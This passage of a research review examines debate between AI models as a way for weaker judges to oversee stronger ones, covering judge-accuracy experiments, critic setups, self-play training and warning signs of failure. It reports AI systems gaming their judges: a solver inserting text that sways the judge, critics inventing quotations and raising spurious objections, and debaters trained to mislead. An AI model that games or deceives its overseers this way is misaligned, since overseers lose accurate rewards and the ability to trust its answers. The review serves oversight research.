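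Small experiments can easily miss a real benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the judge's accuracy from 75% to 85%, an experimenter needs roughly 250 independent verdicts in each condition. Several verdicts on the same question provide less information than the same number on different questions, because their errors tend to be correlated.

### Averaging over right and wrong advisers

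In consultancy, the judge's score depends on how often the consultant has the right answer. Suppose a judge believes 90% of the consultants who argue for the right answer and 50% of those who argue for the wrong one. If half of the consultants are wrong, the judge's accuracy is

½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%.

If the experimenter tested only consultants arguing for the right answer, the same judge would score 90%, and consultancy would look better than a debate with 85% accuracy. A judge who believed every consultant would score 100%. Averaged over consultants arguing for right and wrong answers, that judge scores 50%, because half of the consultants are wrong.

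Experimenters who assign answers to consultants at random should still average the two rates instead of pooling the verdicts. If 30 consultants are assigned the right answer and 20 the wrong one, the judge in the example gets 27 + 10 = 37 of 50 verdicts right, or 74%. That is four points above the average of the two rates, only because more consultants were assigned the right answer by chance.

The average doesn't predict how accurate the judge would be with an ordinary adviser. If advisers were right 84% of the time and the judge believed them at the same rates, the judge would be right about 84% of the time, as would someone who believed every adviser without reading anything.

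### Experiments with a hidden text

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first tests on reading questions. People argued about difficult passages, for one turn in the first experiment and two turns in the second, and the judges could look at the passages themselves. According to Kenton and colleagues, the arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either experiment.

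Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge and let the judge decide when to stop. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A rough 95% interval for the difference is about 0 to 20 percentage points, so the benefit could be large or close to zero.

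Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0, and judges were better calibrated in them, with an error of 11 percentage points rather than 17. But the researchers added consultancy only about four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed in that time. Some of the difference may come from who took part and how much practice they had.

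When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 74% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. So judges can do well in consultancy simply because the consultant is bad at arguing for wrong answers.

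Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most convincing one. In the main experiment, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge.

| Experts | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
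| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 92.5% with the full story. Debate therefore closed about 63% of the gap between the judge's floor and that ceiling, while consultancy closed only about 13%.

The 60% accuracy for people judging alone comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the comparison isn't exact. But accuracy after debates varied only between 86% and 92% from batch to batch, so differences in difficulty probably don't explain the 28-point gain.

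Human judges were also good at knowing when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts from ordinary debates that judges gave with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were correct. The same threshold worked much less well in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

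The most encouraging result is that the judge became more accurate as debaters became better at winning, because the true side improved more than the false side. If this trend continued, debate would work better with stronger models. The judge became less accurate, however, as consultants became more persuasive.

### Nine tasks with and without an information gap

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results depend on hiding a text from the judge. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Five sets hid nothing from the judge and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The last set combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

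Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. The comparison with the judge alone is less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone, article hidden | Debate compared with judge alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

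GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant judges for supervision, since they are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. When nothing was hidden from them, debate helped them little or not at all. A p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it's one of many comparisons. When there was an article, every judge did best when it just read the article.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong, none of which involved a hidden text. Half were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge made a logical error. The losing debater often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use the point. The other half were questions about common misconceptions. Six of those were ambiguous, and the false side won by interpreting the question in a way that suited its answer.

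### When the chooser picks the wrong answer

In the experiments above, someone is assigned to defend a wrong answer. A real system would normally argue for the answer it prefers, which would sometimes be wrong. Kenton and colleagues studied this with open debate, where one debater chooses which answer to defend, and open consultancy, where a consultant chooses an answer and defends it without an opponent.

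The researchers reused the assigned debates. They asked the debater model each question directly and treated whichever debater had been given that answer as the chooser. The chooser was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images.

In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as readily whether it had picked the right or the wrong answer. When there was an opponent, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy.

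Overall accuracy can be a bad guide here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chooser is right 84% of the time. With a lone consultant, the judge is right 95% of the time when the consultant is right and 15% of the time when it is wrong. With an opponent, these figures are 87% and 50%. Overall accuracy is then 82% for open consultancy and 81% for open debate.

The two look equally good, but the judge approves 85% of the wrong answers in the first case and only 50% in the second. That difference matters a lot to a developer who wants to train the model on these verdicts, because each approved mistake rewards the model for being wrong. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would be right 84% of the time, more often than either judge, but would never catch a mistake. Experimenters should therefore report the judge's accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong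 answers.

### A critic for a visible answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The judge sees the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, and has to decide whether the answer is correct. The stronger model defends its answer, and a critic, another copy of that model, says whether it agrees and why. The baseline has no critic.

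Since the critic may agree, this isn't a zero-sum debate with assigned sides. It's closer to asking for a second opinion.

The researchers scored judges with macro-F1. For each label, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many answers of that kind it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 74% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.43, because its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

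| Stronger model, judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checks for itself, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
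| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a sample of correct verdicts. The first three gains are statistically significant. The first shrinks to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions, and the researchers regard that as the safer estimate. In these three pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

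Debate made the judge more accurate when the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was when shown only the answer, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to rely on.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers say that five pairings support a hypothesis, not a law. Still, a developer can measure their first condition before setting up a debate, at least on questions with known answers. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that more obvious test didn't predict anything.

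### Letting the experts change their minds

Having two experts argue against each other may not be the best way to use them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues compared debate with a cooperative method. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They had the models in each pair answer difficult exam questions separately, and kept the 620 questions on which exactly one model was right.

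In the debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depended on. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
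|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge after cooperation | 62.1% |
| First answers of the better model in each pair, no judge | 64.6% |

One of the two answers is always right, so choosing at random would score 50%. The debates did not help these judges choose between the answers. The judges did better with two consultants who never replied to each other. Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, but it did slightly worse than accepting the better model's first answer.

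The judge contributed very little to the cooperative result. GPT-4o-mini accepted the experts' agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they reached one. This makes it possible to work out when cooperation should win. Suppose that

- a judge picks the right side of an unresolved disagreement with probability *q*,
- the experts fail to agree in a share *d* of cases, and
- when they do agree, they are right with probability *c*.

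If the judge accepts every agreement, its accuracy is *q* after a debate and (1 − *d*)*c* + *dq* after cooperation. The difference is

(1 − *d*)(*c* − *q*).

Cooperation therefore wins when the experts' agreements are more reliable than the judge's own choice between two arguments. If 62% of agreements are right, a judge who would pick the right debater 50% of the time should accept the agreement, and one who would pick the right debater 75% of the time should ask for a debate. (This simplifies a theorem by Jiang and colleagues about weak judges.)

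Their results for stronger judges fit this. Cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each set of questions, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger judges. The differences are small and come from only one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so they may not hold for others.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts honestly try to find the answer, and argue that dishonest experts would harm debate and cooperation similarly. This seems too favourable to cooperation. A debater gains by exposing its opponent's lie, but two cooperating experts might agree on a falsehood, as Jiang and colleagues warn, and the judges in their study accepted nearly every agreement. The results are good evidence about honest experts who make mistakes, but little evidence about experts who want to mislead.

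### Why some experiments find a gain

The clearest gains in accuracy come from experiments that hide a text from the judge. The judge starts near 50% accuracy and can't work out the answer alone, so almost any relevant passage helps. A judge who can see the whole problem already has an opinion, often a good one, and may abandon a right answer because of the debate. This may have happened to Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

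If the judge sees the same information as the debaters, it has to be weaker than they are but able to follow their arguments for debate to help. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 7B was probably too weak, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as its debaters. Khan and colleagues had similar trouble in earlier trials. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, debate beat the best simpler method on only one of ten benchmarks. They also found no gain when the weaker Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters.

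The debaters must also know the answer, or at least know more about it than the judge. Khan and colleagues found that debaters lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. The cooperation experiment had a similar problem because the researchers kept only questions on which one of the experts was sincerely wrong. A model that is more capable on average isn't necessarily more capable on the questions in the test.

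This may be why the critic helped in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, while the debates in the 2024 experiments helped little without a hidden text. In that paper, the researchers measured the critic's advantage on the actual questions instead of inferring it from the model's general ability. The newer judges may also be better at checking arguments, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

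Short debates probably weren't the main reason Parrish and colleagues found no benefit. Kenton and colleagues got about the same accuracy with one turn as with three, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. In the three successful pairings with a critic, the judge's verdict after reading only the opening matched its verdict after reading the whole exchange 94% to 99% of the time. Human debates may be different, because in a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie.

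The judges' training may also explain why they were often no more accurate with a debate than when answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models get much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. If so, some training in judging might help.

### Quotations or opposition

In the hidden-text experiments, the judge can't see the story, but the debaters quote from it. A sceptic could say that the judge gets more questions right because the quotes let it read more of the story, not because the debaters argue against each other.

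In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the AI judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Kenton and colleagues conclude that checked quotations probably contribute more to the judge's accuracy than the arguments do. They add that if further rounds don't help, pointing out an opponent's mistakes may have little benefit, even though it is supposed to be the main strength of debate.

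But the amount of quotation can't be the whole explanation, because consultants could quote too. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and pairs of debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did worse with the consultants. Khan and colleagues gave consultants the same quotation checker as the debaters and twice as many words per turn as each debater, yet their AI judge scored 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate.

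A consultant doesn't supply the other side's quotations, which an opponent has every reason to show. This benefit of opposition comes from having both sides select evidence, and it doesn't require the debaters to answer each other.

A direct test would give the judge three versions of the same dispute. In the first, one expert presents quotes supporting one side. In the second, two experts each present quotes for their own side without seeing the other's case. In the third, the two experts can also reply to each other. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the first two versions would measure the value of having both sides, and the difference between the last two would measure the value of letting the experts reply. All three versions should have the same total length.

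Existing results suggest that most of the benefit would appear in the second version, since one round of simultaneous speeches usually does as well as several. In Jiang and colleagues' study, two separate consultants even did better than debaters who argued for five turns.

The May experiment gives the best evidence that a second expert can help even when the judge can see all the text, so the critic's help couldn't have come from supplying quotations. More advocacy didn't explain the gain either, because on the programming tasks, a second independent consultant didn't help the judge as much as the critic did. The judge needed someone who might say the answer was wrong. But the critic was also free to agree, so the experiment supports independent checking more than it supports making one expert oppose the other.

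### From known answers to unknown ones

A good result on questions with known answers shows that the judges tested, with the debaters tested, were more accurate on those questions. It also rules out some reasons for pessimism, because if judges couldn't find the right answer to a clear-cut question about a short story, it would be hard to believe that they could judge a new scientific claim correctly.

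Developers want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody can check, and such questions differ from test questions in ways that probably matter. Experimenters remove ambiguous questions from their tests and keep those on which careful readers agree, so the debater on the true side can usually point to definite evidence.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the true side can quote a decisive passage and 55% of the time when it can't. In a test where nine out of ten questions have such a passage, the judge scores 86.5%. If only three out of ten of the questions that matter have one, the judge will be right 65.5% of the time. Nobody would see the drop, because nobody has the answers. (These figures are invented.)

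The false side may also be weaker in the test than it would be later. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up too easily. Their 84% judge accuracy would then partly reflect mistakes by the false side. Khan and colleagues note that their models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, so the results may not apply to a model that has learned to deceive.

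Experimenters can narrow this gap but not close it. They can use questions that experts can answer and the judge can't, and check whether debate still helps as the questions get harder and the judge gets weaker by comparison. They can also check whether it still helps as the debaters get more persuasive. The evidence on this second test is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller improvement, mainly when there was an article to quote.

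The same difficulty affects the advice from the May experiment, which is to check whether the critic beats the judge on the kind of question the developer cares about. The developer needs some of the answers to do that. For a question nobody can check, the nearest substitute is an older question of the same kind whose answer is now known, such as a forecast that has been resolved or an experiment that has since been run. The models must not have seen the result, and the developer still has to argue that the old questions resemble the new ones.

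## Training debaters on the judge's verdicts

Debaters stay the same when experimenters only measure a judge, but training uses the judge's verdicts as a reward, so the debaters change in whatever way earns more reward. A judge who was accurate before training can then become inaccurate, even if only the debaters have changed.

As an invented example, suppose a judge is right in 90% of ordinary debates, but one misleading kind of argument fools it 80% of the time. Untrained debaters on the false side use that argument in 2% of debates, so the judge is right 88.6% of the time overall. Training rewards debaters for using the argument whenever it fools the judge. If the false side comes to use it in half of all debates, the judge is right only 55% of the time. Someone who tested the judge before training would hardly have noticed the weakness.

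### One training loop

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate short stories that the judge couldn't read. They first taught it the format with transcripts of earlier debates. After that it learned through self-play, which means debating copies of itself:

1. The experimenters draw a question with two answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong.
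2. One copy of the model defends each answer. The experimenters choose one copy, say Alice, to learn from this debate.
3. Each debater gives two speeches. Whenever it is Alice's turn, the model writes two versions of her speech, and the debate continues separately from each. It therefore has four possible endings.
4. The judge reads all four debates and gives a probability that Alice's answer is right. Each version of a speech scores the average probability over the endings that follow it.
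5. An update makes the model more likely to write the version with the higher score.
6. The experimenters repeat the process with Alice defending the other answer.

Suppose one of Alice's openings leads to endings at 70% and 60%, and the other to endings at 50% and 40%. The openings then score 0.65 and 0.45. The researchers convert the two scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first opening:

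*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here *P* is about 80%. If the scores had been 0.65 and 0.64, *P* would have been about 52%, and such a small difference would hardly have changed the model. A debater can also learn from a debate it loses, because one losing speech can still score higher than another. This partly provides the useful feedback that Demski wanted for debaters who are still learning.

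The researchers also tried using the logarithm of the judge's probability as the score, but the resulting model won only 41% of its debates against one trained on the probability itself.

The training update doesn't depend on which answer is correct. This is one reason to train the same model on both sides, because if nobody can answer the question, a developer can't tell which copy should get the training meant for the true side. Self-play also keeps the debaters about equally skilled, so the judge isn't just comparing a strong debater with a weak one. The copies also have the same knowledge, which helps each detect the other's lies.

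### Training a model to argue for falsehoods

Half of this training rewards debaters for misleading the judge, even though the goal is an honest system. Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs of speeches in each of two rounds of training, drawn equally from both sides of 1,252 questions. So 3,756 pairs in each round compared two speeches for a wrong answer, and the update favoured the one that misled the judge more.

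Supporters of debate can reply that the speeches are only a means of training the system to give true answers. In the original proposal, the trained system just gives its answer, without a debate. The false side is there for the true side to learn to beat, and it has to argue well because a debater who has only faced weak lies won't learn to expose convincing ones.

This defence is much weaker for assigned debates. When the experimenter assigns the answers, training never rewards the model for choosing the true one. The model gets better at arguing but not necessarily at answering questions. A developer who wants an answer therefore has to hold a debate and rely on the verdict, so the false side's speeches matter a great deal.

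The main objection is that the same model argues both sides, so the developer can't delete the false side after training. When the model talks to users, it may still be able to use what it learned about misleading a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned to exploit their rewards could also become misaligned more generally. The paper's experiments don't show whether debate training makes a model less deceptive elsewhere, a question the researchers leave for future work.

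Letting a debater choose its answer only partly solves this problem. Suppose a solver chooses an answer and a critic earns points when the judge rejects it. When the solver is right, the critic can earn points only by misleading the judge. If the solver is right three times out of four, the critic is in this position for most of its training.

### Trained debaters and trained consultants

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, with extra training on people's verdicts from earlier experiments. Before that training, the model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right. After it, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters learned.

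During self-play, the model's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% at the start to 67% at the end. Over the same period, the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points. A 2023 attempt to train debaters had shown no significant gain.

The researchers report a p-value below one in a million for this rise. A 4-point rise on 433 questions couldn't produce such a small value with one debate per question, so the test presumably pooled several debates on each question. Debates on the same question aren't independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

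Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end, but did not become more accurate.

The researchers then compared four ways of presenting the models' speeches, averaging over all stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
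| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

This is close to the direct test of quotations against opposition suggested earlier, except that the consultants and the debaters were trained differently. Hearing both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap in accuracy between one consultant and a debate, and it doesn't require either side to reply to the other. Debates with one turn, which allow no reply, were also as accurate as those with two. The debaters wrote what looked like refutations, but there was little sign that these affected the verdicts.

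An opponent may still matter during training because it discourages repetition, which may work on a judge who hears only one side but looks weak beside a speech full of evidence. By the end of training, the debaters were quoting 96% more words from the story than before self-play. The consultants were quoting 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first.

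The debaters' improvement also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they hadn't trained with. Across the stages of training, their win rates under GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they were partly learning the original judge's weaknesses.

These are encouraging results, but they come from a small model, and a more capable one might find lies that this one couldn't.

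### Two experiments with mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes debates with no assigned sides and no information hidden from the judge. A solver answers a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic responds, and a judge decides whether the final answer is right. One model, of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both solver and critic. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which gives eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If six of them approve the answer, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

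The researchers tested whether a critic reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to encourage. They compared debate training with the same training without a critic, and with training on the correct answers, which served as a rough ceiling on performance.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
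| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap to the ceiling, but the gain is only two points. The researchers acknowledge that they overstate the statistical certainty of their results by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The researchers put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to influence the judge with text that imitated other participants, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training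 then.

The comparison isn't quite even, though. To keep the debate stable, the researchers made each update about a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the stability may therefore come from slower training. However, the debaters seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through, and accuracy still didn't fall. A baseline trained equally slowly would help separate the two explanations.

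Instructions made little difference to what the models eventually learned. The researchers told most of the critics to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did so, but later it rarely conceded and looked for minor ambiguities to complain about. In another experiment they told the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode that too, bringing it to about the same peak accuracy as usual. The reward defeated the instruction to be honest as well as the instruction to be wrong. (The researchers call this a mild test, since a model following a prompt may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.)

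When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, adding a rebuttal by the solver helped. The answers improved even though the arguments were often bad. The critic invented quotations in the debates without a rebuttal, and the solver resorted to accusations and capital letters when it could reply.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that the critic needs to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, but even such a critic may struggle to convince the judge. The DeepMind model learned to recognise wrong answers when the researchers rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

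*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, and this problem grew worse during training.

The solver's answers can improve while the judge gets worse, because the solver only needs the judge to approve right answers more often than wrong ones. In a hypothetical case where harsh criticism makes the judge reject 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, a right answer still receives an average reward of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1. The solver therefore has a reason to be right, although the judge is now mistaken about most right answers. A developer who only wants a better solver might accept that, but one who wants to use the verdicts can't.

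The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. Wells and colleagues used a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that could already solve most of their problems and recognise most wrong solutions. The DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The DeepMind problems left more room for improvement. The word limits on critics also mattered, because in early trials without them the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate. The researchers think that training with debate will lead debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

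It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn at all. In the DeepMind team's preliminary trials, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, which the team took as evidence that solver and critic must learn together. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who sampled many responses and kept the best, as a less compute-intensive substitute for training. Gould and colleagues found that adding criticism improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic as well added little. If that result holds up, a developer could get much of the benefit without rewarding a critic for misleading anyone.

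### Yudkowsky and Irving on much abler systems

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for many years. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's view that superalignment, or making systems safe when they are far more capable than people, is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

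Yudkowsky's claim covers much more than judges. It could be true even if a well-run debate would reward the truth, because the institutions building these systems might be unable to run one well enough. An experiment showing that debate works would therefore not be enough to refute him.

Irving's optimism about debate comes with conditions. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote, argue that debate could solve outer alignment for superintelligent systems, meaning that training would reward the behaviour the developers want. They say this would also require:

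- *Exploration guarantees.* Training has to try enough strategies to find the honest ones that win. A model that never tries a better answer can't earn a reward for it.
- *A solution to obfuscated arguments.* Otherwise training could reward them.
- *Good human input.* Debate can't turn mistaken human judgements into a reliable reward.

The training experiments don't show that anyone can meet these conditions. In a separate comment, Irving says that experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect the problem. It is therefore not reassuring that they haven't reported it. He hopes for more experiments with people and for sets of questions designed to expose such arguments.

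The systems in these experiments were also not much more capable than their judges. The DeepMind judge could solve about 67% of the new problems by itself, while the trained solver could solve 75%. The researchers answer that developers might use each generation of models to judge the next, which would keep the gap small. But a judge can pass its mistakes on to the model it trains, which would then be the next judge. Nobody has tested whether judges would keep rewarding the truth over many generations, so the experiments don't come close to settling the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving.

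### Signs that training is going wrong

The clearest sign is that reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. To see it, a developer needs some questions with known answers. Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 such questions right both early and late in training, but the judge's verdicts change:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the judge approves | 65 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong answers that the judge approves | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
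| Solver's average reward | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 79% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The solver's reward has gone up by a third, although its answers are no better. The judge's accuracy has fallen by only six points, because most answers are right and the judge now approves nearly everything. The DeepMind researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is

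(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge approves, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. It falls in the same way if a critic gets the judge to reject nearly everything.

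Testing debaters on new questions doesn't guard against their exploiting the judge's weaknesses if the developer looks only at the judge's scores. In the DeepMind experiments, the judge's rewards rose almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills apply to particular kinds of problem. A trick that works on a few training questions may therefore work on any question.

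In an assigned debate, the main danger is that the false side improves faster than the true side. The developer can't detect this from the overall win rate, because a model debating its own copy always wins half the time. The developer should test new debaters against old ones on each side separately. Suppose the old true side beat the old false side 75% of the time. The new true side beats the old false side 80% of the time, but the new false side beats the old true side 45% of the time, up from 25%. Training has improved the model's lying more than its refuting, so the developer should stop training.

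Rewarding debaters with the probability the judge assigns to their side, as Arnesen and colleagues did, also pushes the judge's mistakes toward high confidence, because a lie that leaves the judge 95% sure gets a higher reward than one that leaves the judge 60% sure. A developer can check the verdicts that the judge gives with at least 90% confidence. If clearly more than a tenth of them are wrong, filtering by confidence will no longer protect the next round of training.

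A developer can spot some signs that debaters are exploiting the judge without knowing the correct answers. The judge's explanations may get shorter, as they did in the DeepMind baseline, or a critic that used to concede may stop conceding. Debaters may repeat themselves more while winning more often. A developer can also show the same debates to a judge that wasn't used in training. If the gains disappear with the new judge, the debaters have probably learned the old judge's weaknesses. If the gains remain, that is a better sign, but both judges may share a weakness.
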